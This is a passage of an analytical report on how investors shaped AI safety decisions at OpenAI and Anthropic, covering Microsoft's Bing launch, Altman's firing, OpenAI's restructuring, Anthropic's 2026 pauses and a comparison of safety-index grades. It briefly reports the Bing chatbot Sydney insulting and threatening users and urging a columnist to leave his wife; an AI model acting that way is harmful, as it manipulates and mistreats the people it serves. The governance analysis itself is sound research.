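OpenAI had a reason to overlook the test. It had been negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment since the summer of 2022 and had no other major supplier of computers. No published document shows that this was why Altman kept quiet, and he may have thought the test was minor. There is no public evidence that the test hurt anyone.

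Microsoft already had the model and a licence to build products with it, so it didn't have to persuade OpenAI to release anything. A safety framework that binds only the developer can't prevent an investor with that access from deploying the model. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to bind both companies, but it depended on Microsoft to submit its plans for review.

McCauley also testified about another missed review, saying Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, didn't need to go to the safety board. A news report carried by Sarkari Forms places that model's launch in India, but the report probably merges two incidents, since OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo a year after the Bing test.

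### Bing launches first

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that ran on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name on March 14. OpenAI spent about six months working to make GPT-4 safer and more reliable before that release.

The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon insulted and threatened users. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Within ten days of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, saying that very long chats could confuse the model. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing so quickly without further training. Microsoft's spokesman has said that a predecessor of the Deployment Safety Board reviewed and approved the launch.

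If both accounts are right, either OpenAI had doubts but approved the launch anyway, or some of its staff had doubts that its reviewers didn't share. Microsoft's commercial motive was plain. Google dominated web search, and Nadella said at the time that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

The damage was mostly embarrassment, and Microsoft fixed the worst of it quickly. Microsoft's brand didn't make it more cautious than OpenAI, even though it was a large company with much more to lose. In the earlier model of delay, an investor favours waiting if an accident would hurt its other businesses badly enough. Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose in search and much to gain.

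### The board fires Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors voted to remove him, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a report requested by other directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI.

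The board's complaints were mainly about honesty and oversight, but some involved releases. The directors had received no notice of ChatGPT's launch, and McCauley and fellow director Helen Toner learned of it from social media. Altman called ChatGPT a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Microsoft's test in India was one of the warning signs that led to the firing, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

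Microsoft had no seat on the board and no say in its vote to fire Altman. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he had no prior knowledge of the firing. Murati called him and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Such short notice is hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2023) claim in January 2023 that OpenAI was in effect handing control to Microsoft until it repaid the investment.

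By Saturday evening, a day after Altman's firing, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file on Monday morning for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees. It estimated the cost at about $25 billion, including the unvested shares that staff would lose by leaving. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave.

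The board, including Sutskever, reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Sutskever testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of mind "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

Nadella presented the hiring offer as a way to limit the damage. He testified that it was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join competitors. His texts fit this account, since he kept helping Altman negotiate a return after making the offer. But the offer also meant that directors could no longer hope most employees would stay for lack of a better alternative, so the board could keep its decision only by risking nearly the whole staff.

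Employees had their own reasons to support Altman. Many were loyal to him, and his firing endangered an upcoming deal in which some would sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They might have left without Microsoft's help, though probably more slowly and for several different companies.

### Who joined the new board

While Altman negotiated his return, he discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella replied "No" to one candidate, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" to another. The candidates' names came out at the trial. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged objecting to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

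Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined later. But Microsoft didn't always get its way. The economist Larry Summers joined even though Smith thought he was "too risky", and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the one to "personally vet and approve" the nonprofit's new directors, according to California Insider. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The texts support an account between these two. Altman had strong reason to listen to Microsoft that week because his strong position came from its job offer, but Summers's appointment shows that he didn't treat Microsoft's doubts as final.

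Microsoft's objections protected its business. None of the people it suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". That was reasonable, since OpenAI had nearly collapsed in a weekend. But Toner and McCauley left the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried their replacements had less safety experience.

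OpenAI's long-term safety work also shrank in the following year. In 2023 it had promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or with the team told the New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2%. Researchers there believed OpenAI was saving the best hardware for products, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and later that year told Campbell it would dissolve her team as well.

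There is no evidence that Microsoft asked for any of this. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, which may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI couldn't get more elsewhere and couldn't use the chips it gave to safety research for ChatGPT. But computing power was scarce across the industry, and OpenAI itself made the promise, knowing how much it had.

On November 29 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its new board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft 'Non-Voting Observer' Status*. Microsoft had pushed for the seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), but gave it up the following July. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because OpenAI had made enough progress. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, which may have been a stronger reason.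 An observer learns of problems early, but Microsoft's influence had never depended on attending board meetings.

### Microsoft's price for the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced it would replace its capped-profit subsidiary with a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. Investors would get ordinary shares with no cap on their value. Musk's suit was partly about this plan, and OpenAI couldn't carry it out without Microsoft.

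Microsoft's Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but that its approval rights over major decisions covered the restructuring. A large investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. If Microsoft refused, OpenAI would be unable to restructure and would lose that investment.

Most of the known bargaining was about price. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because its capped claim would amount to a larger share of the company. Microsoft agreed to a 32.5% stake, which shrank to 27% after SoftBank invested. At the $500 billion valuation used for the deal, the 27% stake was worth about $135 billion.

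Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work, although OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Six days after the deal closed in October 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

The most important change for governance concerned AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep such a powerful technology under a charity's control, and it was the nonprofit's strongest source of leverage over Microsoft. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had been reached.

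Now an independent panel of experts must verify any claim of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel decides. Those rights cover models made after AGI, with what the companies called appropriate safety guardrails. The panel removes much of the temptation to exaggerate, but the nonprofit can no longer use the clause to keep its most powerful models from Microsoft, which answers to shareholders.

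David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more. Their argument was about money, but a rich nonprofit can still have little control over what a company releases.

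### Who can stop a release

Before the restructuring, OpenAI had begun to write down who could stop a release. *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (Tong, 2023) describes a plan, published in December 2023, under which executives would decide on releases but the board could reverse their decisions. In May 2024, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to oversee major model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

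The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in the two states, made these powers firmer. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a set of conditions, announced in October 2025:

| Subject | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Directors | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
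| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it |
| Independence | The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can't be a director of the company |
| Changes | OpenAI must notify the authorities before significant changes to its governance |

On paper, this is stronger protection than Anthropic has, because OpenAI's committee can stop a launch and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace directors, cannot. The rule on shareholders' interests also leaves OpenAI's directors no legal excuse for releasing a dangerous model to protect Microsoft's returns or pay a cloud bill.

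The people who hold these powers are less separate from the company than the rules suggest. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two did not. The Foundation also had little capacity of its own. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, according to GeekWire. A committee without its own experts has to rely largely on the company's staff to tell it whether a model is dangerous, and executives can leave things out, as the old board found with ChatGPT and India.

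Microsoft can't appoint anyone to the committee. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft did after the deal, but its power over directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

### Looser ties and new investors in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

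OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that the rate stayed at 20%, citing a source who had spoken to CNBC. OpenAI wrote that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so reaching AGI would no longer end them. Total payments are capped, at $38 billion according to The Information.

The limit on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft slightly weakens Microsoft's interest in quick releases. At a 20% share of revenue, OpenAI would reach the limit after $190 billion in sales. If it does so before the end of 2030, holding back a model for three months would delay some payments but wouldn't reduce the total. If it doesn't, any sales lost to the delay would reduce the total.

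OpenAI's cloud bills matter more. Prior (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. In the following quarter it recorded $10 billion, about 11% of all its revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. At that size, the two companies depend on each other. Nadella had worried about this for years. In 2022 he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, referring to how Microsoft had once been a small software supplier that depended on IBM and later outgrew it.

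OpenAI's new investors further reduced its reliance on Microsoft. Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July 2026 and owned roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Most of that money was originally conditional, but now that Amazon has paid it, Amazon can no longer pressure OpenAI by withholding it. SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in the February round, which it estimated would raise its stake to about 13%. SoftBank doesn't sell a leading AI model, so it has less reason than Microsoft or Amazon to want OpenAI's technology for itself.

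The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* still put Microsoft's stake at 27% in April. But OpenAI's February funding round had closed at the end of March, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would dilute Microsoft's stake to about 23% unless it bought more shares.

A dispute with Microsoft would now do OpenAI less harm than in 2023, when Microsoft was its only cloud provider. But Amazon and SoftBank also want OpenAI to grow, and neither has publicly asked it to release models more slowly. OpenAI has gained more freedom to disagree with Microsoft about where to sell its models than about withholding them from sale.

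### Shares, contracts and staff

Microsoft's ownership gave it less power than its contracts did. Its stake gave it no vote when the board fired Altman. Its veto over the restructuring came from a contract, although it held that veto alone because of the size of its investment. In India and with Bing, Microsoft used its licence to OpenAI's technology, and a company with the same licence but no shares could have done the same.

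In November 2023 Microsoft's decisive power was its ability to hire OpenAI's staff, but that also depended on the contracts. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the rights, people, computers and data to continue without OpenAI, then added, "We are below them, above them, around them." OpenAI's researchers could have kept working with GPT-4 at Microsoft within weeks, on the same computers. Google could have offered the same salaries, but they would have had to leave their models behind. Microsoft's shares mainly gave it a reason to act, since it had $13 billion to protect.

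Microsoft would now find that offer much harder to repeat. OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold since 2023. If the cost of replacing employees' shares rose in proportion, hiring them all would cost around $250 billion rather than $25 billion. The licence also gives Microsoft less of an advantage now that it is no longer exclusive.

Employees can still threaten to leave, which is what made the offer work. They might do so if the Safety and Security Committee stopped a major release, because their shares could lose value and they could move to any of several companies. The attorneys general barred directors from considering shareholders' interests in a safety decision, but had no power to stop employees from quitting over one.

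## Anthropic's safety decisions while investors held large stakes

Much less is public about what Amazon and Google tell Anthropic than about what Microsoft told OpenAI. The best substitute for their private messages is to compare Anthropic's main safety decisions of 2026 with the decisions that would have served its investors' interests. A decision is good evidence of independence only if the investors had reason to oppose it, and some of these decisions suited them.

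| Decision | What strategic investors would probably want | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises to pause on its own (February) | Fewer promises that could interrupt sales or chip orders | Removed them |
| Limits on military use of Claude (February and March) | A quick settlement | Kept the limits |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Wide sales, but also protection from the model's hacking ability | Gave it only to selected organizations |
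| General release of new frontier models (November) | Release, unless their own models would gain from a wait | Paused it |
| Training of the next model (November) | No strong preference about a short delay | Delayed it by at least six weeks |

### Dropping the promise to pause

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, charged that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Constantin (2026) reported the charge in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Under those commitments, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, even if competitors such as OpenAI and Google carried on.

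The change suited Anthropic's investors. A long pause would have cut the cloud providers' resale fees and the value of all investors' shares, and chip makers might have lost later orders. Anthropic closed a funding round the same month it made the change, and its largest cloud commitments, about $231 billion to Amazon and Google, began in April and May. A company about to commit that much money has good reason to avoid a promise that could stop it from training new models, but no public document links the change to these deals.

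Competition explains the February change just as well. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. The statement said each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A developer with no strategic investors would face that pressure too, so the change can't show whether Amazon or Google had any influence.

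Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise in February, which shows the limits of its governance structure. Zinner dates the Long-Term Benefit Trust's current right to elect four of the seven directors to the same month, so the trust was gaining formal power over the board at about the time of the change. Either the trust's directors agreed with the change or they didn't think it was worth opposing.

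### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military but refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept its restrictions in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

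The dispute threatened the investors directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first declared that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Under that rule, the three companies might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of their largest cloud customers.

All three investors said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defense, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But Microsoft had its own reasons to oppose a rule that let the government cut off a supplier over a contract dispute. Its support isn't evidence of what it thought of Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance, or of what any of the investors advised in private.

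This decision is still the best evidence of independence among the five. Anthropic risked losing a customer, its standing with the government and possibly its access to computers, and it could have avoided these risks by changing a contract. The investors would have been better off with an early settlement, whatever they thought of the principle.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

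The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all owned Anthropic shares, and Broadcom, which bought some in November. Apple and JPMorgan Chase were also partners, which suggests that the list was not simply a favour to investors, although it looks like one. Anyone choosing the companies whose software matters most to the world's security would probably have picked the big cloud providers, whoever owned Anthropic.

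Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to favour caution. They run a large part of the world's servers, so a wave of hacking would hit them and their customers first. Restricting the model cost them some resale fees but gave them time to repair their systems. Anthropic's investors therefore had little reason to oppose its cautious decision.

Partners could use the model through the three big clouds or directly from Anthropic. A parity clause would allow this, since the same limits applied everywhere. One drawback is that three companies with competing models got an early look at Anthropic's most capable one.

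### The pauses announced in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposed legislation to slow AI development and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Only three weeks earlier, on November 9, the company had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Announcements* page. The cloud providers that resell Claude would normally dislike a pause, but they had new models to sell, so this one will cost them little until customers start expecting the next release.

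The other was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

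That explanation mentions no investor, but this is only weak evidence that none took part, because a chief executive would seldom mention a shareholder's advice in such an essay.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, who might be able to tell whether the company changed its plans.

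### What six weeks costs

Spread evenly, the $70.7 billion of commitments that Anthropic must pay in the year from September 30, 2026, comes to

$70.7 billion × 6/52 ≈ $8.2 billion

for every six weeks. This isn't the price of the delay, because Anthropic owes the money either way and can use most of the computers to run the models it already sells. At their third-quarter rate, those models bring in about $7.8 billion in six weeks, which nearly covers the bills due over the same period, though not salaries and other costs.

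The delay's real cost comes later, if the next model is released six weeks late and Anthropic loses six weeks of the extra profit the model would have earned. Nobody outside the company knows how much that is. At the invented $800 million a month used in the earlier example of a developer with a take-or-pay contract, the loss would be about $1.1 billion, which is around a seventh of the $8.2 billion and about 1% of what Anthropic had just raised by selling shares.

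The true loss could be smaller, because research continues during the delay and the company might make up some of the time. It could be much larger if OpenAI or Google released a better model in those six weeks and customers switched to it permanently. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's willingness to delay is weak evidence of its independence, because a delay costs its investors little. Amazon's 14.6% share of a $1.1 billion loss would be about $160 million. Amazon and Google still get their minimum cloud payments, and chip makers can deliver on the same schedule.

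The decision didn't hurt Anthropic's share price either. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That added about $28 billion to the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic and $26 billion to Google's.

The rise doesn't show that shareholders reward caution. The price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares were up only about 8% in early trading, so something later in the day may also have contributed. Some buyers may also have expected Amodei's proposed laws to hold back Anthropic's competitors. Still, an executive who wanted to extend the delay could now point out that the first announcement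 hadn't hurt the share price.

### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the delay slows the arrival of dangerous abilities by two to three days, although it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Delaying pretraining by six weeks sets Anthropic back by only a few days, largely because its research continues in the meantime. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods, and the next model will benefit from them when pretraining starts.

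The estimate leaves out the delay's main purpose. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, or the extra work makes the model more trustworthy, the benefit could be large even if dangerous abilities arrive on almost the same date. That benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the time, and nobody has published an estimate of it.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lifland's group expects the wait to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps to it throughout a period of very rapid progress. It would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office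 work by about four.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. The wait Anthropic will accept alone is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei would impose on everybody, which suggests how much he thinks competition limits what Anthropic can do by itself.

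### The critics and Anthropic's replies

The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few signers have a competing interest because they lead other AI companies.

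The statement mentions investors only as people Anthropic tries to attract with its reputation for safety. It doesn't accuse Amazon or Google of making Anthropic less safe. If Anthropic does try to attract investors this way, strategic investment could give it a reason to appear careful, which would benefit the public only if appearing careful required real precautions.

According to Constantin, one of three charges that the Center for AI Safety made alongside the statement was that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to shareholders as an advantage. Mowshowitz read the registration statement similarly, as a business plan built on self-improving AI, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals, and thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Promising to sacrifice profits would make the shares harder to sell, so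 the wish to attract investors probably did affect what Anthropic told the public here.

Amodei's essay, published twelve days after the statement, defends the company's general strategy of trying to show that careful practices are commercially viable, so that other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei accepts that this works best for a leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, but argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

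In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example while in second place.

The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February. The November delay partly answers this, because it shows that the company will still slow down on its own. But the old commitment would have applied even when a pause was expensive and investors were angry, whereas Anthropic can choose the timing and length of a voluntary delay. If investors do have influence, they can use it more easily when the company makes a new decision each time.

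Third, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills through lobbying. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Amodei took a firmer position in the November essay, writing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

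Other critics think delays of this size could not be enough. Lifland's group wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. They disagree about how hard AI is to control and what China would do, and would disagree even if Anthropic had no strategic investors.

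### What else could explain the decisions

Competition explains the February change and the short waiting period better than it explains the November delay, because the delay gives rivals six weeks to catch up. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions could lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their safeguards.

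Government pressure could explain the pause in releases. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. After that, Anthropic may prefer to hold a model back itself, and its resellers may agree, since a forced withdrawal disrupts their customers too. Political power in Washington is also about to shift, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. Anthropic has more credibility in that debate if it already follows some of the rules it proposes.

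The founders' beliefs probably matter most in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic held out even though doing so was expensive and it could easily have given in. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down and argued that commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse. Amodei had also demanded safety commitments at OpenAI in 2019, years before Anthropic had any investors. But the same founders approved the February change, so their beliefs don't always lead to caution.

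The share sale could explain some of the timing. Anthropic introduced its new models on November 9, began pitching potential shareholders the next day, and announced the delay only after the listing. New models make shares easier to sell, and a delay is easier to afford with $117 billion in the bank. It was also a useful moment to answer critics. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies.

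The investors' public statements about slowing down roughly match their interests. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call in September, Parekh reports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if every developer slowed down. Microsoft and Google would also sell less, but they build models too and would gain time to make them safe without falling behind. They supported slowing the whole industry, which doesn't show how they would react if Anthropic stopped alone for a year.

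Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An extension of several months would test Anthropic's independence much better than the initial six weeks, because by then the models released in November would be losing customers to newer ones, the cloud providers' fees would be falling, and Anthropic's next bills would be due.

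## Safety practice under different kinds of ownership

Some AI developers have minority strategic investors, some are part of a large company, and some answer mainly to one founder. Comparing them might show what Anthropic would have done with different owners, which can't be learned from its own decisions. If strategic investors weaken safety, developers that have them should have worse safety practices than similar developers without them.

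The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### How the experts graded nine companies

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents, news reports, tests of AI models and a survey of the companies. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

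Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

The index gives each company's legal form but not its shareholders, so the ownership column below relies on other public information.

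| Developer | Ownership | Overall grade | Current harms | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Minority strategic investors | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Minority strategic investors; a nonprofit appoints the board | C (2.28) | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | Builds AI in-house; its founder has most of the votes | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ |
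| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong; minority strategic investors | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba | D- (0.87) | C- | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which its founder leads | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Set up and funded by its founder's hedge fund | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | Minority strategic investors | F (0.33) | F | F |

The two best-scoring companies and the worst-scoring one all have minority strategic investors. The chip-equipment maker ASML became the largest shareholder in the French developer Mistral in 2025, and Nvidia also invested. The Chinese developer Z.ai took money from Alibaba and Tencent before it went public. The four companies with minority strategic investors average 1.54, against 1.21 for the four that are part of a larger company. That difference is small compared with the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

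The pattern looks much stronger among the five American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 1.33. But if ownership had nothing to do with the grades, Anthropic and OpenAI would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten. OpenAI is also barely ahead of Google DeepMind, with the same grade in three domains and a lead of a third of a letter grade in each of the others.

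Founder control isn't consistently linked to better or worse safety practice either. Between the December 2025 edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. When one person controls a company, its safety practice probably depends a lot on what that person wants.

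A controlling founder can also easily drop a legal commitment. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, and its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society. It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, and still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

Anthropic now also belongs partly in this group because of its founders' special share, but the experts graded the company months before its listing.

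### Grades for documents and grades for behaviour

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. xAI answered earlier surveys but not this one, which may partly explain its fall. Reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors also lowered its grade.

Ownership can affect how much an AI developer publishes about safety. A developer that has to attract outside investors has a reason to document its safety work, while a division of a large company can get its budget without doing so. Strategic investment could therefore raise a developer's safety grade without making its models safer.

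The index also counts ownership directly. One governance indicator is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. The evidence sheet that the institute's staff prepared for the experts had only one line on this for Google DeepMind: "For-profit company (part of Google)". The link between ownership and governance grades is therefore partly built into the index. But leaving out the governance domain doesn't change the order of the top four companies.

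Policies for employees who report safety problems show no such gap. The institute's staff scored the quality of these policies out of 10 and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company got more than 1. Large companies have compliance departments that can write such policies, but having a good policy doesn't guarantee that a company will treat these employees well. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it, and mentioned complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

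The current harms domain comes closest to measuring behaviour, because it relies mainly on tests of the models and records of real incidents. Anthropic still scores highest there, but OpenAI only ties with Google DeepMind, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both score higher than Meta.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a newer index released on December 1, measures only how models behave. It tests whether they refuse harmful requests, including when users try to trick them, and still answer harmless ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all release open-weight models.

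Part of that gap comes from how the models were tested. Artificial Analysis ran the open-weight models without the safety filters that a commercial service can add, but tested the closed models through their developers' own services. This is realistic, since a criminal who downloads a model can leave the filters off, but it means a low score may reflect the decision to publish a model's weights more than who owns the developer.

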